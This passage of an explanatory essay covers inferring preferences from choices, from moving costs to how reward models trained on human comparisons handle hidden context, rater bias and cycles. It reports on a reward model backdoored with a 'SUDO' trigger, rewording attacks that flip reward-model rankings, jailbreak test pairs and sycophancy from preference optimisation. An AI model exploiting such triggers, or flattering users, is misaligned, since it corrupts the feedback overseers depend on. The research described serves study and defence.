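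To separate these explanations, Ransom and two colleagues asked people how likely they would be to move in hypothetical situations where there was no doubt about job offers. The answers implied an average moving cost of $54,000. It was $155,000 for people who described themselves as rooted where they live, and under $27,000 both for those open to moving and for those who wanted to move but couldn't. The group figures aren't directly comparable with the overall average, because almost half of the participants were rooted, which alone would put a simple average above $54,000. The large difference between the groups still suggests that much of the estimated cost is attachment to home.

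Attachment to a place is a real reason to stay, but it leads to different predictions from a cost incurred with every move. Ransom describes work by Howard and Shao (2025) on the share of people who live in a different state than they did t years earlier. The moving-cost model predicts that this share grows in proportion to t, but in the data it grows in proportion to the square root of t. If 3 per cent of people live elsewhere after one year, the model predicts 27 per cent after nine years, while the square-root rule gives 9 per cent. Growth is slower partly because many people move back. If the moving-cost model is right, a city that pays people to move there can expect them to stay, because leaving would mean incurring the moving cost again. If they are still attached to their old home, they may leave once they have collected the money.

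## Do reward models trained on human comparisons invent reasons for people's judgments?

Reward models probably do invent reasons for people's judgments, at least for confident wording, but researchers have rarely shown this directly. A reward model may score long or confident answers higher because raters wanted them, because raters were misled by them, or because they happened to be better in other ways. An economist who infers an absurd moving cost can check it against what removal firms charge. Researchers have no similar independent measure of how much people value the qualities of a chatbot's answers, so most of the evidence is indirect.

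### One score for many raters

The people who compare answers for a chatbot company have different tastes and knowledge, and may be following different instructions. The reward model's training data contain only the prompt, the two answers and the verdict, and the model has to give each answer a single score, whoever judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected a verdict but is missing from the data. This includes who the rater was, what they were trying to judge, and lapses such as failing to notice a mistake.

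Raters' standards may also change over time. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies a rise in "both are bad" votes, which made up 17 per cent of the total. It attributes to the voters any part of the rise that it can't explain by measured changes in the prompts, models and interface, but a change that nobody measured could also be responsible.

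Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the model's scores rank answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is called the Borda count after a voting rule. This assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. The result holds because, as described earlier, a fitted Bradley–Terry model matches each item's total number of wins.

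A ranking by average win rate can differ a lot from a ranking by average utility. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of the users have high incomes. For them the information is a slight nuisance, worth −1 point, while for the others it is worth 20 points. Its average value is then

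0.2 · 20 − 0.8 · 1 = 3.2 points

But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves out the grant, so the reward model scores an answer that mentions it ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.4 points lower. A chatbot trained on these scores will leave the grant out. The votes and scores would be the same even if the information were worth 2,000 points to low-income students, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. Read literally, the scores describe a typical user who mildly dislikes hearing about grants, although everyone in this example has a firm preference.

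The majority doesn't always get its way either. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

| Answer | Value to raters | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Most raters prefer A to both B and C, and A also has the highest average utility. But the reward model ranks B first, because B beats C 90 per cent of the time, while A beats each of the others only 60 per cent of the time. The fitted scores predict that people will choose B over A 54 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent.

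Hidden context is often harmless. The scores still rank answers by average utility if the context only adds independent random amounts to the answers' utilities, all drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Raters' passing moods might meet this condition, but the grant information doesn't, because its value varies between users far more than the value of most other answers does.

No other method of analysing comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Suppose one answer is worth 3 points to half the raters and −1 to the others, for an average of 1. A second answer is worth 1 point to half the raters and −3 to the others, for an average of −1. Each wins half its comparisons with an answer worth 0 to everyone.

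Raters who understand the Borda count also have a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to come first can vote for C over B, even if they prefer B, because this lowers B's win rate.

### Similar votes from raters who agree

Raters don't need to have different tastes to produce votes like those in the table. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater who would value the answers correctly after careful thought but has limited attention. The log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

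log-odds = η + β · (difference in real value)

Here β measures how well the rater notices the difference in value, and it can vary from pair to pair. The term η is a bias toward one answer that is unrelated to this difference, caused for example by the answers' order or format.

In Xing's example, all raters would value A at 2 points, B at 1 and C at 0 if they thought carefully, and η is zero. B's advantage over C is easy to see, while A's advantages are hard to notice. With one choice of β for each pair, raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent. These figures almost match those behind the table, and the reward model again ranks B first. An analyst who sees only the votes can't tell whether raters want different things or would all prefer A but overlook its advantages. Giving raters more time would help only if they were overlooking something.

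For the same reason, a nearly even vote can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few raters notice. A standard reward model gives the two answers similar scores in either case. Xing considers this dangerous because the most important flaws, such as a subtly misleading claim in a fluent answer, may be the hardest to see.

### Giving each answer a range of values

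Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed levels of utility.

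The spread comes from patterns in the wins and losses that single scores can't reproduce. In the table, B nearly always beats C, yet A beats both equally often. The model can approximate this by giving A a very large σ, as if A's value depended on something missing from the data. It also correctly gives A the highest mean.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. At first, networks could predict from the prompt which instruction the rater had followed. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction, so that the instruction became hidden context. They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one harmful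 answer.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and σ | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and σ, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

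The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of their range of scores instead of the mean. All of the improvement came from this caution, since ranking by the mean favoured the harmful answer slightly more often than using a single score did. A harmful but helpful answer scores well under one instruction and badly under the other, so its range is wide and its 1st percentile is low.

The estimated ranges can also reveal that there is hidden context. When the researchers trained the version with a mean and σ on helpfulness alone, the answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in estimated utility. The figure was 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. This drop doesn't show what the hidden context is, and with ordinary data there may be no purer dataset for comparison. The hidden context in this experiment was also partly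 artificial, and the researchers scored existing answers but didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

Caution also has a drawback that the experiment couldn't show. At worst, including the grant information is worth −1 point, while leaving it out is worth 0. A cautious chatbot would therefore leave it out and also fail low-income students, even if it had an exact model of how users' values varied.

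### How well does one score fit real votes?

Xing also looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena. After Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models remained. Like Okahara and colleagues, Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part, which made up 4.2 per cent of the total. In simulated votes that followed Bradley–Terry exactly, the cyclic part averaged 2.5 per cent by chance, and a share as high as 4.2 per cent was rare (p = 0.008).

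The votes therefore don't quite fit one score per model, but the misfit is small. After correcting for chance, Xing estimates that even the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a coin toss. The misfit was largest for programming questions, which may take more attention to judge. Xing points out that this doesn't show that inattention is the cause, because pooling votes across people and prompts can also produce cyclic patterns.

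Majority preferences can have a cyclic part and still form a consistent order. In the example with three answers, most raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which ranks the answers A, B, C. But the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.2 instead of zero, so no scores fit the preferences exactly. Singh and Davidov note that preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part outweighs the rest.

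The Arena data also show a context effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and found that comparisons between closely related models are more one-sided than the scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the votes that had a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. On average, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times for other pairs of models from the same company. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

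The voters needn't be irrational to produce this effect. Near-copies share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were further from even than predicted, whereas overlooking small differences would have brought them closer to even. But voters called more ties between versions of one model (44 per cent, against 35 per cent for unrelated models), and some of these ties may come from differences they overlooked.

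It isn't clear how much this matters for reward models. Arena gives each language model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores individual answers to a particular prompt, so Bakshi and colleagues present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. Correcting for the effect also barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The researchers tested menus of three answers too, and a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but the judges were language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports rates of intransitive verdicts for AI judges of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5, but these figures don't measure how consistent people are.

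Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the scores are free of bias. Suppose confident wording adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds in every comparison, although raters would give it no weight if they thought carefully. If the model adds 0.5 points to the score of every confident answer, it reproduces all the votes exactly. Xing shows that the same is true of any bias that adds a fixed amount for each answer, such as a liking for familiar formats. Such a bias causes no cycles, so tests for cycles can't detect it.

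### Wants, biases and correlations

Suppose a reward model gives a long answer more points than an equally good short one. Raters may want long answers because they find the detail useful, in which case the scores are right. Or length may bias their judgment, because a long answer looks thorough and they don't check it. Bradley–Terry has no term for such a bias, so the reward model treats it as something raters want. Of the possible explanations, only this one clearly attributes the extra points to the assumption that raters are rational.

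It may also be that raters ignore length altogether, but longer answers tend to be better. Suppose each comparison is between a correct answer and a wrong one, raters choose the correct one 90 per cent of the time, and it is the longer one 70 per cent of the time. The longer answer then wins

0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 66 per cent

of the comparisons. A network that can measure length but can't check facts will give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66 points. More rational raters wouldn't remove this bonus.

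*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for Direct Preference Optimization. In its model, preferences depend only on certain core features of the answers, but the trained model can still rely on other features. This can happen because winning answers have more of a feature on average, or because the feature is correlated with a core feature and so helps predict the winner. Both causes depend on which comparisons are in the data, so the problem can persist even with unlimited data.

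Several methods identify which features predict raters' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives the example of a feature that marks answers with several paragraphs and headers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead turns comparisons into written principles that developers can inspect for bias. These methods show what raters tend to choose but not why, so they can't distinguish what raters want from biases or correlations.

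Movva and colleagues found that Arena users tend to vote against answers that refuse a request, often in favour of toxic ones, probably because the users wanted what they asked for. The reward model didn't invent that preference, though a developer may not want to train a chatbot on it. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 per cent without reducing general performance. In another dataset, giving each rater their own weights for subjective features improved predictions of their choices. This suggests that people differ in their tastes, although they could also differ in their biases.

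*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), a controlled study, provides the best evidence of a bias. The researchers instructed language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive answers.

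These crowdworkers were asked whether the answer was factually wrong, not which answer they liked, and confident wording made them less likely to notice errors. The effect therefore can't be just a preference for confidence. The main weakness is that the researchers knew their hypothesis when they made the reference judgments, which they acknowledge weren't strictly unbiased.

Two other results from the study suggest that raters' overall impressions affect their judgments of detail. When shown an answer to a different question, crowdworkers rightly marked it irrelevant but also wrongly marked it less factual. The researchers also report a priming effect, which is relevant because few recent studies seem to have measured order effects in human raters.

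It is less certain that this bias ends up in reward models. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did, and assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. A reward model trained on such ratings would very likely score confident answers higher. But some raters may simply like decisive answers, and good answers may also sound more confident, so we don't know how much of the correlation comes from missed errors. Llama 2, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than another model at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

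The evidence about length is harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues describe a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style. The style may have distracted people from the errors, or they may have liked it enough to accept some risk of error.

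Reward models may also favour answers that agree with the user. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising for human preferences can make a model less truthful and more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Users may enjoy agreement, or mistake a false answer for a true one because it matches their beliefs. Agreement could also be a useful clue to the truth if users are right more often than not. The loss of truthfulness shows that favouring agreement can do harm, but not which of these explanations is correct.

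### Rewording that reverses the ranking

If a reward model's scores depend on features that people don't care about, changing only those features may reverse its preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this with three kinds of change:

- In the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrites the words that most affect the scores while trying to preserve the meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times, until the ranking of the two answers flips.
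- In the added-phrase test, the better answer gets a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one gets a sentence vouching for it. The researchers try up to five pairs of phrases.
- In the trigger test, the word "SUDO" appears at the end of the prompt. This test applies only to a reward model whose makers deliberately corrupted 10 per cent of its training examples so that the word would reverse its preferences.

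The researchers began with pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly and counted how many of these rankings flipped:

| Reward model | Safety: paraphrase | Safety: added phrase | Truthfulness: paraphrase | Truthfulness: added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
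| Corrupted model, 7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The trigger word flipped 92.5 per cent of the corrupted model's correct rankings on the safety data and 96.9 per cent on the truthfulness data.

These rates don't show how often an ordinary rewording would flip a ranking, because the procedure searches for one that does. The first three models also initially ranked fewer than 29 per cent of the truthfulness pairs correctly, when guessing would get half right, so the flips occurred within a small and possibly fragile subset.

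The researchers tried two ways to repair the scores without retraining the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in the altered answers. One method suppresses the 200 features whose activity increased the most. The other trains a small correction to the score based on all the features.

The trained correction restored 81 to 100 per cent of the rankings that added phrases had flipped. For paraphrases, it restored 21 to 65 per cent on the safety data and 52 to 82 per cent on the truthfulness data. It also flipped up to 15 per cent of the rankings that had been correct without any changes. Suppressing features worked best against the trigger word, where it restored about 95 per cent on both datasets.

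The repairs worked less well on changes that differed from those in training. For one of the Skywork models on the safety data, the correction restored the original ranking in 81 per cent of flips caused by phrases used in training, but in 69 per cent of those caused by new phrases. For paraphrases by a different language model, the figure was only 18 per cent. In the corrupted model, suppressing 200 features chosen at random worked almost as well on paraphrases as suppressing the selected ones (34.8 per cent compared with 35.4 per cent). The selected features therefore don't seem to explain why paraphrases flip the ranking.

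The trigger test shows directly that a reward model can treat a meaningless word as a reason if the word predicts the labels in its training data. For the other tests, the study assumes that people would still rank the altered answers in the same order, but it didn't check this with people. The assumption is plausible for careful paraphrases, so the changes in ranking there probably come from features that people don't judge by. It is more doubtful for the added phrases. If confident wording makes people overlook errors, a sentence vouching for an answer may sway them too, and a reward model that changes its ranking in response may be reproducing a human bias instead of relying on something that doesn't affect people's judgments.

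## How can a real hidden factor be told from an invented one?

Choices that look inconsistent are sometimes rational, because the analyst has missed something about the options that mattered to the chooser or has pooled people who want different things. But an analyst can invent either explanation for almost any data, so a good fit to the original choices is little evidence for it.

### The guest who declines the last apple

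Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would take an apple if there were two. No fixed values for "an apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices. They even break regularity, as the attraction effect does, because adding a second apple makes her willing to take the first. Fitting a standard choice model to equal numbers of both occasions would make her appear nearly indifferent between having an apple and going without.

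In fact she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Her preferences are consistent if the analyst treats "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different options. She ranks taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Although the person may like tea just as much as before, the offer of cocaine has changed what they believe about the acquaintance. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something else, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

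These examples are the best argument for assuming rationality. An analyst who assumes that the guest has a reason will look for it and may discover that she is being polite. If the analyst blames random error instead, her politeness will be treated as noise, and a robot that relies on this analysis will sometimes hand her the last apple.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) shows how to include manners in a model of rational choice. The analyst lists the options that a norm forbids on each menu. A choice then counts as rational if it is at least as good as every permitted option. For the guest, the list needs only one entry, which forbids taking the only apple.

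### What free redescription costs

The same method can make almost any pattern of choices look rational. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. These preferences appear to form a cycle, but the cycle disappears if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different options, because Herb can then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

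Since this works for any cycle, no pattern of choices counts as evidence against rationality. Under Bossert and Suzumura's method, an analyst can likewise make any choice the best permitted one by declaring that a norm forbids everything the person didn't choose. Bossert and Suzumura say they don't endorse arbitrary norms, but their formalism doesn't exclude such norms. For the same reason, rewards that depend on the situation can fit any behaviour in IRL.

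In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), the philosopher John Broome uses this problem to argue against a view that goes back to David Hume. He describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational, but that some patterns of preferences are. If people may redescribe their options freely, no pattern is irrational either. Broome therefore proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other.

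In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. If it really is cowardly to turn down mountaineering and stay at home, Broome's rule lets us split "home" into a cowardly and a harmless version, which makes Maurice's preferences consistent. Herb cares only about the return, which is the same for his two versions of Fiat, so the rule presumably wouldn't let us split them.

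Filipović objects that the rule is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Suppose Maurice instead avoids staying at home because he knows he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after turning down a trip to real ones. To decide whether feeling silly justifies splitting the option, we have to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly, which is what the rule was supposed to help us decide. Filipović also asks why Herb's hatred doesn't count if feeling silly does.

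The philosopher James Dreier raised another objection, which matters more to an analyst. A reason that would make someone's choices rational may not be the reason they had. The guest, for example, may have left the last apple because it was bruised. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) endorse this objection in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*. Broome's rule is about which preferences are rational, but the analyst wants to know what caused the choice. The rule can therefore admit an invented cause that would make the choice rational and exclude a real but irrational one, such as a superstition.

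Baccelli and Mongin add that redescribing options often saves a principle only by emptying it of content. If each option's description includes the menu it is on, no option appears on two menus, so choices can't violate the requirement that they agree across menus. They would prefer an explanation from which the puzzling choice follows.

Baccelli and Mongin also ask whether people apply an explanation everywhere it should hold. In a thought experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, someone prefers 100 million francs for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But the same person prefers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million to an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. Expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each prize by its probability, can't fit both choices. A popular explanation is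 that winning nothing hurts more if you turned down a certain fortune. Baccelli and Mongin reply that someone so prone to regret should also regret taking the certain 100 million when the draw would have paid 500 million. They then tried formal theories of regret and disappointment, which could either keep the principle that Allais's choices threaten or reproduce those choices, but not both.

### Different people or one inconsistent person?

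Choices can also look inconsistent because they come from people who want different things. Suppose that three groups of 100 people each vote on three options, and everyone has a consistent ranking:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Votes for the winner** | **A: 200** | **B: 200** | **C: 200** |

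If a third of voters rank three options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. Regenwetter's professor had these same three rankings on different days. An analyst who sees only the totals might infer that a typical person has circular preferences, or is indifferent and votes at random, even though every voter has a clear and consistent ranking.

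Once we allow for hidden variety, several versions of it may fit the same choices. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Fishburn that different mixes of preferences can produce identical choice frequencies. For example, suppose half of one café's customers rank the drinks tea, coffee, juice, water, and the other half rank them coffee, tea, water, juice. In a second café, half rank them tea, coffee, water, juice, and the other half coffee, tea, juice, water. Whichever of these drinks are on offer, both cafés will sell them in the same proportions. But tea lovers prefer juice to water in the first café and water to juice in the second.

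Stronger assumptions can remove this ambiguity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, study populations with exactly two types of people, each of which follows Bradley–Terry. They prove that with five or more items, the pairwise choice frequencies determine both types' scores, apart from exceptional cases. Four items aren't enough because they give only six frequencies for seven unknowns (three score gaps for each type and the share of the first type). Five items give ten frequencies for nine unknowns. The theorem helps an analyst who already knows that there are two types, but it can't be used to show that the types exist.

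### Several orderings inside one language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply the idea of hidden variety to single language models. They asked seven fairly small models (7 to 35 billion parameters) to choose between all pairs of 50 items in four tasks. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

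The researchers first tested whether a single ordering could explain the answers, using a requirement called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. For example, if A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter and requires 90 per cent. Any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from a common distribution satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, whatever the shape of that distribution.

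Chawla and colleagues compared the average shortfall from this requirement with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated data sets, where the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and this held when they analyzed one set of instructions and one order at a time. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

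With so many answers, even tiny deviations are statistically significant. The typical excess over the simulations was 0.02 percentage points for one model's answers about cities and about nine points for another model's moral choices. The simulations also rely on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

Violations of strong stochastic transitivity don't have to come from several orderings either. Someone who can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome might pick each half the time, but would always take Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to always choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome, but they would still sometimes choose Rome. The noise isn't independent, because whatever makes Paris attractive on a given day applies to both Paris trips. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish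 such shared noise from multiple orderings.

The orderings come from fitting a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each answer comes from one of these components, picked at random according to their weights, and some answers are coin tosses. The effective number of orderings summarises the weights. It is 1 if one component has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally.

They also fitted the mixture to existing human votes on the moral dilemmas and found 2.57 effective orderings. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15 per cent belongs to a third ordering that the paper doesn't name. Hidden variety is a natural explanation here because the votes come from many people.

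For the language models, the results are harder to interpret:

| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
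| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.*

Cities have only one true order by population, but the method finds nearly five orderings in OLMo's answers. Averaged over the seven models, it finds 2.3 for cities and 2.4 for half-lives, more than the 2.0 for jokes, where tastes can legitimately differ. The number of orderings therefore doesn't measure how many value systems a model has.

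Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual results to persistent confusion about particular items. In the mixture for DeepSeek's answers, for example, Denver ranks third in two components and 41st in the largest component, although it is really the 19th largest city. This is plausible, but a single ordering with a few uncertain positions would be a simpler explanation than several orderings. A mixture can represent uncertainty about Denver only by adding another complete ranking of all 50 cities. If two cities each have two possible positions, independent of each other, the mixture needs four rankings to cover every combination, and three such cities need eight. Some of the extra orderings in the moral choices may have the same origin.

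OLMo's 4.86 is also suspiciously close to the maximum of five. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that, for many common mixtures, the inferred number of components keeps growing with more data if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong. If the analyst sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up there. The paper doesn't study mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, so its result is only an analogy here.

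Chawla and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with known orderings. With a single ordering, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. They report good results for up to four components and worse ones for five, especially for components with little weight. But the synthetic data always came from the mixture model itself. The test therefore shows that the method can often find separate orderings when they exist, not what it finds when shared noise or a few doubtful items cause the violations.

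The other evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts answers. The researchers left out a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and a single ordering to the rest, and predicted the missing answers. The mixture did at least as well as the single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But a flexible model can predict better without its components being real, because it only has to fit the pattern that a single ordering misses. The gains on half-lives illustrate this, since nobody would conclude from them that the models giving the answers hold several coherent opinions about physics.

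### Tests that go beyond the original choices

A new menu is a harder test than a missing pair. If the analyst has only relabelled the guest's options as "the apple when there is one" and "an apple when there are two", the labels don't predict what she will do with a basket of three, whereas if she has good manners, she should take one. Offering her one apple and one pear would show whether her rule concerns the last apple or the last piece of fruit. In the headphone example, the test can also show that the green badge is an invented factor, if the shop drops the decoy but keeps the badge.

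Some false explanations still predict people's choices correctly when they are given many new sets of options. For example, Bob, the smoker, would behave in much the same way whether he was addicted or loved smoking. Steinhardt proposed testing inferred utilities in many situations that did not occur, but he admits that it isn't clear how to train a model to pass, because nobody usually observes those situations. A reader commented on his essay that a reliable predictor need not be a cause. Siblings' eye colours, for instance, predict each other almost everywhere, but neither causes the other.

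The analyst can test whether something is a cause by changing it and leaving everything else alone. The shop could show the badge to a random half of its customers and keep the menu the same. With about 170 customers in each half, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in B's share that the fitted model predicts, from 50 to 65 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 52 per cent, it would need nearly 10,000 in each. Often the analyst can't change only one thing. A longer chatbot answer usually has different content, and a guest who finds a single apple in her hotel room may be hungrier than she was at dinner. The experiment also can't separate wants from biases, because if the badge raises sales, customers may value it or it may just draw their attention to B.

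A placebo test applies the method to a case where the supposed cause can't be present. Milk was the placebo for the theory of rational addiction, and city populations can be one for the theory that language models contain several value systems. If the method finds the cause in the placebo too, its original result needs a better explanation. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the placebo may lack the feature that misleads the method in the real case. For example, if cigarette sales respond to demand in a way that milk sales don't, a test on milk can't reveal the resulting error.

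Repeated choices by the same person can show whether a cycle comes from combining people with different preferences. In the example with three groups, each person who compares all three pairs will give a consistent ranking. Suppose instead that everyone is alike and independently chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time. The totals are the same, but each person's three answers now have a one in three chance (8/27 + 1/27) of forming a cycle. Linked choices would also distinguish the two cafés. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the general point that data on joint choices across menus can help identify the mix of preferences.

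Such data are harder to collect than single votes. When questions are repeated, people may remember their earlier answers and give them again to seem consistent. If the questions are days apart, people's preferences may have changed, as the professor's do. Even a stable cycle in one person's choices doesn't show whether that person is making a mistake or, like Maurice, has a reason that applies to only one of the pairs.

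The analyst can also ask people for their reasons. Dreier suggests asking about choices that can't occur. If Maurice's explanation is right, he should prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. Filipović replies that Herb could pass a test like this by sincerely reporting suitable preferences between imaginary versions of Fiat. This objection is serious if the test is meant to show that Herb is rational, but less serious if the analyst only wants to know what motivates him.

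Baccelli and Mongin think asking people about their choices can work in cases as simple as Sen's, but doubt that people could say whether they divide up the outcomes of Allais's gambles as a theorist does. People may also know what politeness requires but choose for some other reason. Asking can also change the choice, since the attraction and compromise effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions. It therefore helps to ask after the choice and use the answer to predict another choice. If the guest says she was being polite, we would expect her to take the last apple when everyone else at the table has turned it down.

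## Which changes reduce the problem, and what does each cost?

The smallest change to a standard model is to measure how noisy people's choices are instead of assuming it. Researchers often set the noise parameter β to 1 for every kind of evidence, although steering a robot along a difficult path is harder than saying which of two paths is better. Other changes replace the planner, drop the single score or collect a different kind of data, but each requires a new assumption about people.

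### Measuring the noise

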